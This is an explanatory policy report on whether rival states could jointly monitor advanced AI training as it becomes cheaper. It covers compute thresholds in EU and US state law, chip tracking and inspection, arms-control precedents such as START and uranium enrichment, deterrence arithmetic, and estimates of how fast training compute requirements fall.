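# Can states jointly monitor advanced AI if training becomes cheap and they will not share knowledge?

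## What would states have to see in order to monitor advanced AI?

Monitoring advanced AI means collecting information about who is building or running powerful AI systems, where and how. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party is keeping to an agreed rule. Most proposals for doing either across borders rely on the fact that companies have so far needed thousands of specialised chips to build the most capable systems, running for months in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A government that knows where those chips are has a fair idea of who could be building such a system.

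### Weights, chips and FLOP

An AI model is stored as a file containing a long list of numbers called weights. California's AI statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Training starts with largely arbitrary weights, runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the model, and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The long first stage, called pre-training, is followed by shorter ones, such as fine-tuning on data for a particular task. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can then run the model to produce output, which is called inference.

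Training and inference both use compute, a term for both computing power and the chips that supply it. Computing work is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares a total in FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. Laws mostly set limits on total FLOP. An inspector in a data centre can see only the chips, and has to work out the total from how long they have been running.

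Analysts usually measure a facility's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. A newer chip that works twice as fast counts as two. During training, an H100 performs about 4 x 10^14 useful FLOP per second, roughly 40% of its rated maximum, which adds up to about 3.5 x 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 29,000 H100s 100 days. The same run would take 58,000 chips 50 days, or 2,900 chips a little under three years.

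### Why compute, and what it leaves out

A developer needs data and algorithms as well as chips, but data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, explains why chips are easier to monitor and control. Training frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) requires chips, and the compute it takes had doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are easy to spot. Governments can withhold chips, as export controls already do, but they can't withhold ideas. Chips can also be counted, and very few firms supply them. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

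Lawmakers also have reason to favor compute as a measure. Developers can estimate a run's compute before starting it, so a reporting duty can take effect before the model exists. A high threshold exempts universities and small firms, which could not afford to reach it.

All of this depends on training compute being related to what a model can do. The evidence is the scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's error in predicting data it has not seen. More compute lowers the error quite smoothly, but particular abilities can improve abruptly. *The role of compute thresholds* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or multiply until training reached about 2 x 10^22 FLOP, at which point their scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The article argues that all-or-nothing performance is often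 what people care about, and this would surely be true of a monitor worried about a particular dangerous skill. A monitor that knows a run's size can roughly estimate the model's overall ability, but not which skills it has.

The measure can also miss a capable model. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times at inference. That would reduce the chips needed from 29,000 H100s to 290. The paper also lists other ways to stay under a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and reusing parts of old ones. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that nearly every major rule then in force or in draft assumed that pre-training scale drives progress. Caputo suspected that gains from pre-training were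 running out. The warning holds whether or not that is true, because a rule based on one source of ability can miss models that gain ability in other ways.

The purpose of a model is even harder to observe. The same cluster could train a model for drug discovery or one for military targeting, so counting its chips would not reveal which. An observer outside a rack cannot even tell whether it is being used for training or inference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which holds that building powerful AI under current conditions will most likely kill everyone, has studied how states could verify a halt. MIRI's *Summary* of that study points out that most chips used to run AI can also train it, so an owner's claim to use them only for inference may be false. Examining the finished model would not settle the matter, because developers cannot directly verify many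 properties of their own models, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges.

States can use compute to decide where to look. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours a strict international system but still calls compute an indirect proxy for risk. *The role of compute thresholds* recommends using it as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

### What a monitoring system would have to do

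If two governments agreed that neither would allow a training run above 10^26 FLOP without telling the other, what would each need to know?

States would first need each side to declare the AI chips already on its territory, with their owners and locations. Any chips left off the list would be hidden capacity that inspectors would never visit. Even a small omission could matter. A country with 100,000 H100s that left out 3% of them would hide enough computing power for a 10^25 FLOP training run every 100 days.

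States would then need to track new chips from the factory to the data centre. MIRI prefers tracking chips to tracking buildings because many data centres never train AI and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to secure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions three ways developers could still get around this tracking: smuggling chips, tampering with them before installation, and renting capacity in another country.

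Inspectors also have to visit the sites. In MIRI's account, they would count chips, check them for tampering, audit security and set up cameras, perhaps under terms like those of the START nuclear treaties. Existing technology would allow this almost immediately. But a 100-day training run could start and finish between two annual visits, so the cameras, or something like them, have to stay in place.

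A correct chip count shows only the most computing the owner could do. The owner of 29,000 declared H100s could use them for the next 100 days on a training run that breaks the agreement or on answering customers' questions, and the inspector's count would be the same. To tell the difference, the other side needs evidence of what the chips are doing. That evidence could come from activity logs, from re-running a sample of the logged work on hardware both sides trust, or from patterns in power use and network traffic. This is the most intrusive part of monitoring, because the work on those chips is what companies and armies most want to keep secret.

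Judging the evidence would be harder than it sounds. *The role of compute thresholds* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run, without test runs or fine-tuning, whereas EU law also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Two honest governments could therefore disagree about whether the same model exceeds a threshold. If the agreement dealt with abilities instead of compute, the judges would need reliable tests of ability, and MIRI believes that in 2026 AI was still advancing faster than testers could keep up.

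The last step is a response, which could range from a private complaint to cutting off the supply of chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says computer scientists are discussing an arrangement with a response built in. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would refuse access without that notice. This might work well for rented chips, but a firm or defence ministry with its own data centre doesn't depend on an outside provider for access.

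### Rules that governments already apply at home

Some governments already use training compute thresholds, which place extra duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation, measured in FLOP. These rules are the closest thing to an established practice for monitoring advanced AI.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much compute. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce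 them with fines since 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act earlier in 2026 did not change that timetable, as the National Law Review noted. Days before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

The threshold is becoming outdated. The Commission has a duty to adjust it as technology changes, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found in April that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models seemed likely to cross the threshold within months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) records a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. But if a given ability takes less compute every year, a regulator who wants to keep catching models with that ability has to lower the threshold, and will then also catch many harmless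 models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts fine-tuning and later modifications towards the total. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical incidents, and it extends whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The state must review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Reviewers must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers the same models, according to MultiState. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

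The US federal government has no such threshold in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP and on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The state thresholds may not last either, because in September 2026 senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

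*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a threshold. Their outright bans start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold spread. The strictest proposal would also regulate any cluster above 16 H100s, which is two ordinary AI servers. Converting all the thresholds to chips, at the rate worked out above, shows how much the monitoring task differs between them.

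| Training compute (FLOP) | Where the number appears | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Strictest treaty proposal: regulated above this | 3 |
| 10^23 | EU guideline for a "general-purpose" model | 29 |
| 10^24 | Strictest treaty proposal: banned above this | 290 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 2,900 |
| 10^26 | California and New York; revoked US order | 29,000 |
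| 10^27 | Two treaty proposals: banned above this | 290,000 |

### From watching companies to watching states

The laws now in force are domestic and rely largely on what developers report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the regimes it examined has an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every run. A government can accept this domestically because it can demand documents, fine a company that lies and protect the employee who exposes the lie. MIRI similarly calls some of its own verification tools overkill for domestic use, since companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law.

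None of those powers extends across a border. A government monitoring a rival has whatever access the rival grants, plus what it can find out for itself. It may have spies, and it has what arms-control treaties call national technical means, which are satellites and other technical tools for collecting intelligence without the watched state's consent. The watched state may have an intelligence service able to defeat the seals and sensors, and it may be training the model itself. Domestic law rarely covers a government's own training. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's duties apply to those who place a model on the European market, which a secret military model would never enter. Even in the EU, where 27 countries share a single rule, they jointly monitor companies rather than one another.

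As of December 2026, states have no joint system for monitoring AI. Whether one could work depends on whether the activity stays visible and whether states will let each other inspect it. Each fall in the cost of training moves a capable model up the table above, towards facilities that nobody would notice. Satellites can see a 29,000-chip cluster, but seeing it is no help if its owner won't let other states in.

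## When do rival states agree to monitor each other?

Rival states have occasionally let each other's inspectors in, but they have refused much more often, even when an agreement would have saved both of them a great deal of money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats this as a puzzle. Military spending took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016, and two rivals who made matching cuts could save money while keeping the same balance of power. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, doesn't fully account for why they don't make these cuts. A state that wants to prove its honesty can allow more inspections until its rival is satisfied, so it must have some reason not to.

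### Enough disclosure, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base, and perhaps how good the permitted weapons are. Inspections must therefore be likely enough to reveal cheating (the transparency requirement) without teaching the inspecting side so much that it would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned (the security requirement).

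Suppose the watching state insists on at least a 70% chance of catching a violation, but the watched state believes that inspections with more than a 50% chance would leave it open to attack. No level of inspection is acceptable to both, so they reach no agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, some deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, however tempting the cheating. With perfect monitoring, a rival sees forbidden arming as soon as it starts and can respond exactly as it would have without an agreement, so it loses nothing by signing. On this account, agreements fail because inspections would also expose other secrets kept close to what must be inspected, not because of distrust alone.

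The best historical evidence comes from cases where the same governments agreed to limit one weapon but not another. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. The same powers failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors inside the factories could have monitored this. Britain refused inspections, and its Admiralty admitted privately that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level" and were tolerable only while nobody abroad knew.

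A refusal to admit inspectors can be badly misread. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, and the United States took this as a sign of guilt. Yet Saddam Hussein had good reason to keep inspectors out whether or not he had weapons. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while it was trying to have him overthrown. A defence ministry could likewise have security reasons for refusing to open its data centre, and its rivals would probably take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

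However, redesigning inspections can ease this trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept the proposal either. The INF Treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, worked because negotiators limited intrusive access to one production site and devised a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Everyone understood that some violations could go undetected.

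Soviet politics had also changed by then, and the leadership had decided that its generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman has since written a book arguing that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

In any single case, records of generals worrying about spies don't show that the worry decided anything, because archives will always contain such records. The comparison between warships and aircraft is less open to this objection because the governments and the decade were the same.

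### When the weapon looks like a civilian product

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. To identify which, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception*, counting some twice because they changed enough over time. They assessed whether an outsider can tell the military version of each technology from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the two versions look alike, inspectors need closer access, and if the technology is also widely used, that access exposes a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement.

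| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles after about 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that relied on spies or restricted inspections |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear enrichment: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

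They call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles, but in the same period they failed to agree on limits for weapons that attack satellites. Soviet negotiators repeatedly sought limits on the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans insisted the shuttle was civilian but couldn't find a way to prove it. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that a full ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, and that the inspections required to attempt it would disclose too much about American military and civilian activity in space.

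The two papers disagree about why missile limits succeeded. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, and the first limits came in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had become easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union had moved them into hardened silos while its space rockets still stood on open launch pads. Both changes happened, and their effects are hard to separate. For AI, the first explanation suggests improving intelligence, while the second suggests getting states to keep their AI chips in places and arrangements that are easy to tell from everything else.

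### Where AI falls

AI is not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe counted only weapons and weapon platforms, not components such as microprocessors. They still predict in their conclusion that efforts to control military AI will fail. They argue that military and civilian systems will probably look identical from outside, so checking would require access to their inner workings, and that AI is spreading into so many other systems that no state would allow that access. They suggest that states agree on rules for behaviour instead, but acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

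This prediction is about how armies use AI, and an agreement about training might do better or worse, depending on what it limits. AI chips are physical objects with many uses, so counting them resembles counting warships, which states have managed with restricted access. Checking what the chips compute falls in the dead zone. As training gets cheaper, counting chips becomes a poorer substitute for checking their computations. A count of large clusters gives a fair list of suspects while a dangerous model needs 29,000 H100s, but if it needs 290, the list includes a great many ordinary businesses and only checking the computations would help.

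Harack, Trager and colleagues are much more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that states could verify rules about data-centre computations after about five years of serious effort, even assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that algorithms will improve quickly. They agree that states cannot do this today, and even after that effort they expect only limited success with AI-enabled weapons. The main disagreement is over whether a computation can be checked without anyone seeing it. If special hardware could confirm that a rule was followed and reveal nothing else, the trade-off would mostly disappear, and by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning a deal would become possible. Nobody has yet shown such hardware working at full scale between rivals.

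Researchers from China and the West have begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss methods at several stages of maturity and say that finding ones both sides accept will take more research and testing. The governments are at an earlier stage. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the AI safety talks that came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing are vulnerable to worries about access and relative advantage.

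### How likely must detection be?

A simple calculation shows how much monitoring is enough. Let p be the chance that the other side detects a violation in time to do something about it. Let L be what the violator loses if that happens, and G what it gains if it doesn't. A state that weighs only these things will keep to the agreement if

pL > (1 − p)G

which is the same as p > G/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, p has to exceed 0.5. If the gain is nine times the loss, p has to exceed 0.9.

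Nobody knows G for advanced AI, but a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power will think it is very large. The terms of the agreement also affect G. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter less when everyone has some. By the same logic, a treaty that let all parties keep roughly equal models would be easier to police than a ban, under which a lone cheat would have the only powerful model.

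Cheaper training mainly lowers p, the chance of detection. Suppose inspectors can thoroughly check 200 buildings in the time a forbidden training run takes, and only 250 buildings in the country could house one. The chance of finding it is then 0.8, and a penalty slightly larger than a quarter of the gain is enough to deter it. If training becomes so cheap that 2,500 buildings could house a run, the chance drops to 0.08, and the penalty has to be more than 11.5 times the gain. These numbers are invented, and real inspectors would have tips and electricity bills to guide them, but with any numbers the required penalty rises steeply as the chance of detection falls.

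A state can show inspectors what it has but can hardly prove that it has nothing else. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors can reduce this problem by accounting for as much of a finite resource as possible, since whatever they have accounted for cannot also be in a secret site. This works for chips as long as the number left unaccounted for is too small to matter, but as training costs fall, smaller numbers of chips begin to matter.

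The simple condition, pL > (1 − p)G, leaves out the expense of cheating, which is also a deterrent. If a state must spend k to cheat, whether or not it is caught, the condition becomes pL + k > (1 − p)G. As training gets cheaper, k falls towards zero.

Cheaper training also increases the number of parties that could cheat, and the risk of detection has to deter every one of them. Deterrence will fail first for whoever has the most to gain or the least to lose, perhaps a state already under heavy sanctions. If ten parties did try to cheat, and each faced an independent 90% chance of detection, there would still be a 65% chance that at least one went undetected.

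False alarms make cheating harder to deter. If an honest state still runs a risk f of being punished, it has less reason to comply, and the condition becomes (p − f)L > (1 − p)G. With equal gain and loss and a 20% false-alarm rate, p, the chance of catching a cheater, has to exceed 0.6 instead of 0.5. An AI monitor would probably raise quite a few false alarms, since an observer outside a rack cannot tell training from inference.

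AI might also be harder to monitor than the weapons these theories describe. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that arms successfully will soon let its rivals know, because a weapon wins concessions only if the other side knows about it. But a state might gain more by keeping a powerful AI model secret and using it to break into foreign computers or speed up further research. Its rivals could then miss both the training run and the resulting model.

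L, the loss a violator suffers if caught, depends on politics. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to avoid confronting violators in order to protect negotiations. If a government responds to only half of the violations it detects, the expected loss halves, and with equal stakes the detection probability p needed to deter cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Better sensors cannot fully make up for a government's reluctance to acknowledge violations.

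### START and the countable weapon

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) had nearly ideal conditions for monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1991, after four decades of preparing for war with each other. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads. Each country let the other's inspectors visit its military sites, an arrangement that depended little on trust.

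The weapons were large, expensive and few enough to count. Vaynman and Volpe explain that by then long-range missiles no longer looked like space rockets and had few uses, so a visit to a missile base revealed little about the rest of the armed forces. Only two governments had to agree at the signing. Building enough extra missiles to matter militarily would take years, so even late detection would leave time to respond.

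The large size of the arsenals probably helped too. A country with thousands of warheads can show its rival a few sites without putting the whole force at risk, but a country with a dozen launchers may not be able to. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, expects that combining monitoring with security would be harder for relatively small forces, such as those in South Asia. A state with only two military AI clusters might likewise consider it too risky to reveal their locations.

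Even this arrangement depended on politics. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a successor treaty, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The United States could still observe Russian silos by satellite. If an AI agreement relied on equipment inside data centres and one party switched that equipment off, the other parties would have much less to fall back on.

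### Centrifuges and the shrinking factory

Uranium enrichment is the closest precedent for a dangerous technology becoming small and cheap. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for power stations or about 90% for bombs, and the same machines can do both.

The gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was one of the earliest large uranium enrichment plants. The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp describes it in a passage that Milan (2025) reproduces in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. The plant covered 44 acres under a single roof, employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few dozen technicians using gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it at very high speed, could enrich enough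 for one bomb a year in a space the size of a school cafeteria, with power from one diesel generator. Kemp estimated in 2014 that such a plant could cost as little as $20 million.

A centrifuge plant is hard to find because it can be small and gives off little heat or gas. One stage of gaseous diffusion improves the ratio of the two forms of uranium by a factor of 1.004 at most. A centrifuge improves it by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, so 30 to 40 stages are enough for weapons-grade material, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly the same as a canteen, against 10,000 for diffusion, so heat-sensing satellites won't detect it. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure and leak very little gas. A covert plant that turned reactor fuel into bomb material could fit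 in 500 square metres. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, calculated that the motors of 1,000 unshielded centrifuges would give off radio waves detectable only within 0.5 to 3 kilometres, which would help only someone who already knew where to look.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) missed a good deal as a result. Iraq started a secret centrifuge programme in 1987 and had a machine ready to test by January 1991. Iran received its first centrifuge designs in 1987 and worked in secret for more than 15 years. Outsiders exposed the programme in August 2002. When the IAEA gained access to the sites, it learned that Iran had carried out undeclared enrichment experiments and found traces of highly enriched uranium that seemed to have arrived on imported equipment.

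The agency's checks had concentrated on facilities that governments declared. After the discoveries in Iraq, it drew up the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States that accept the protocol must declare much more of their nuclear industry, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples. But accepting it is voluntary. Iran signed in 2003 without ratifying, complied for a time during talks, and resumed enrichment in January 2006. Iran continued enriching after the UN Security Council demanded that July that it stop.

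Wider access also did not change how quickly a declared plant could switch to weapons production. A centrifuge plant making reactor fuel can begin turning that fuel into weapons-grade uranium within days, which Wood and colleagues thought could be too fast for a political response. Owners of a declared inference cluster could start a forbidden training run at least as quickly.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that controls on technology are no longer adequate, because nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. Kemp's team had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, though a few states, such as Libya, still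 struggled because they couldn't run a research programme. He wanted governments to work on the reasons states want the bomb, mainly fear and prestige. Specialists have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for weapons, and the retired diplomat Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, doubted that one article would end the dispute.

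Most of the countries that mastered centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a nuclear weapon. In the condition above, p was low, but for these states G was small because nobody was threatening them, and L was large because they valued their trade and alliances. This is the most encouraging part of the precedent, but it may not carry over to AI. Unlike a bomb, a capable AI model has commercial value, so it is worth having even for a country with no enemies.

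Supply controls, however, may last longer for AI than they did for enrichment, because the most advanced AI chips are extremely hard to make, while Kemp's argument depends on centrifuges being easy to make with ordinary tools. Nuclear specialists also looked further up the supply chain for something easier to watch. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, proposed searching for the plants that make the centrifuges' feedstock instead of for the centrifuges. MIRI's preference for tracking chips over buildings follows the same reasoning. Tracking chips stops helping once a dangerous model needs so few that those already sold, or left off a declaration, are enough.

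### Five conditions for joint monitoring

The theories and the two nuclear cases suggest that rivals can monitor each other under these conditions:

1. There is a visible object that inspectors can count and tell apart from harmless versions. Large AI clusters meet the first half of this and fail the second.
2. Few actors are capable of breaking the rule, and each of them has more to lose than to gain.
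3. Detection comes in time to respond. A battleship allowed years for this, while a large training run may allow about 100 days.
4. Each side can tolerate what inspection discloses, including what it discloses by accident about other weapons or products.
5. Violators expect real consequences, from governments willing to pay the price of imposing them.

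## How fast is it getting cheaper to train a model of a given ability?

How long a count of AI chips stays useful depends largely on how quickly the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls. Nobody knows that rate to within a factor of ten, and published estimates range from about 1.6x to 60x a year. At 3x, the compute needed drops to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, which is California's threshold, could then be matched with less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about two years. At 60x, that would happen in seven months.

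### Three ways training gets cheaper

As chips improve, a dollar buys more compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the increase at about 1.5x a year over six decades, and recent figures for AI roughly agree. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that collects data on AI, the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5x a year. That implies a dollar buys about 1.4x as much compute each year as it did the year before. Better chips reduce the cost of a training run and the number of chips it needs, but the run still takes the same number of FLOP, so it stays on the same side of a legal threshold set in FLOP.

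Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given ability. The term is slightly misleading because most estimates also count the effect of better training data.

Developers can also learn from models that already exist. The most direct way is distillation, in which a small model trains on the output of a larger one. Followers can also save money by not repeating earlier research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went on the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest paid for finding out what works, and followers can avoid that spending if they can learn the results.

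These savings multiply. If better methods cut the FLOP needed by 3x in a year and each dollar buys 1.5x as much compute, the price of a given ability falls by 4.5x. Algorithmic progress and learning from other models are hard to tell apart because developers often don't disclose whether they trained on another model's output. The estimates below mix the two to different degrees.

### What researchers have measured

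The usual yardstick is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C_old FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs C_new to reach the same score, then

compute-equivalent gain = C_old / C_new

If the old method takes 3 x 10^24 FLOP and the new one takes 10^24, the gain is 3x. Estimating this gain from real models requires each model's release date, its training compute and a measure of its ability. Companies often keep training compute secret, and most tests of ability become too easy within a year or two, so there is little usable data.

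The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and others. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 8.4 months, or fallen by a little under 3x a year (recounted in Tadepalli, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). Their model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls that assumption clearly false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of it, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

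Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the problem of expiring tests by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They then assumed that

ability = k log(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much ability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives about 6x a year. The weak point is k. It came from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and depending on the family the answer is 4x, 5x or 20x.

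Aaron Scher took a more direct approach in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and their ability scores come from an index that averages several popular tests. The average of the lines, using weights Scher chose by judgement, is 60x a year, and the median is 16x. As a check, he compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The later one did better with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Taking other evidence into account, he expected about 20x over the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2x and 200x.

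The method is simple but noisy. At one level of ability, the fitted line falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year, which can't be a real trend. The method also uses the lowest compute figure at each point, so underestimates of a model's compute are likely to determine the line.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviewed all of this and raised his estimate to about 10x a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He added that this guess might change from day to day.

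The slowest of these estimates is the only one from a controlled experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a publicly known training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with different combinations of the two, using at most 10^19 FLOP. Better data and recipes together gave a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the whole period. Separately, better data gave 12x and better recipes 3.7x.

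| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, many tests | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, one expert's best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x |
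| Patel and Han, September 2026 | Small pre-training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |

The wide range in the first row comes from a later recalculation with newer data. The narrow range in the last row reflects only the noise in that experiment and is weak evidence about larger models.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates differ partly because they count different stages of training. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, but developers have since gained much from later stages, above all from training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's review lists an estimate that early reasoning models needed about 10x less training compute to reach the same scores on some science and mathematics tests. Some of that reduction only shifts compute from training to inference.

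The answer also depends on whose progress is measured. Unlike the leader, a follower knows that the target is reachable, can often read how others reached it, and may be able to train on the leader's output. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows how much difference this makes, using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among the best models, 80–90% of performance came from using more compute. The compute used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold in that time, while methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold. But the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

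The follower's rate is the relevant one for a government worried that a known dangerous ability will spread. The leader's rate, which is probably a good deal slower, matters more if the worry is that a rival will secretly build something better than anything that exists.

The estimates also depend on the choice of test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared improvement rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, perhaps because developers had been concentrating on mathematics. Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, which raises scores more than usefulness. Epoch AI suspects that this inflates the estimates somewhat, but not enough to account for the fast ones.

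These averages are a poor guide to any particular model. Mertens and colleagues found that two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turned compute into test scores, after adjusting for release date. A monitor that knew a training run's exact FLOP could still badly misjudge the resulting model's abilities.

### Do small developers get the same savings?

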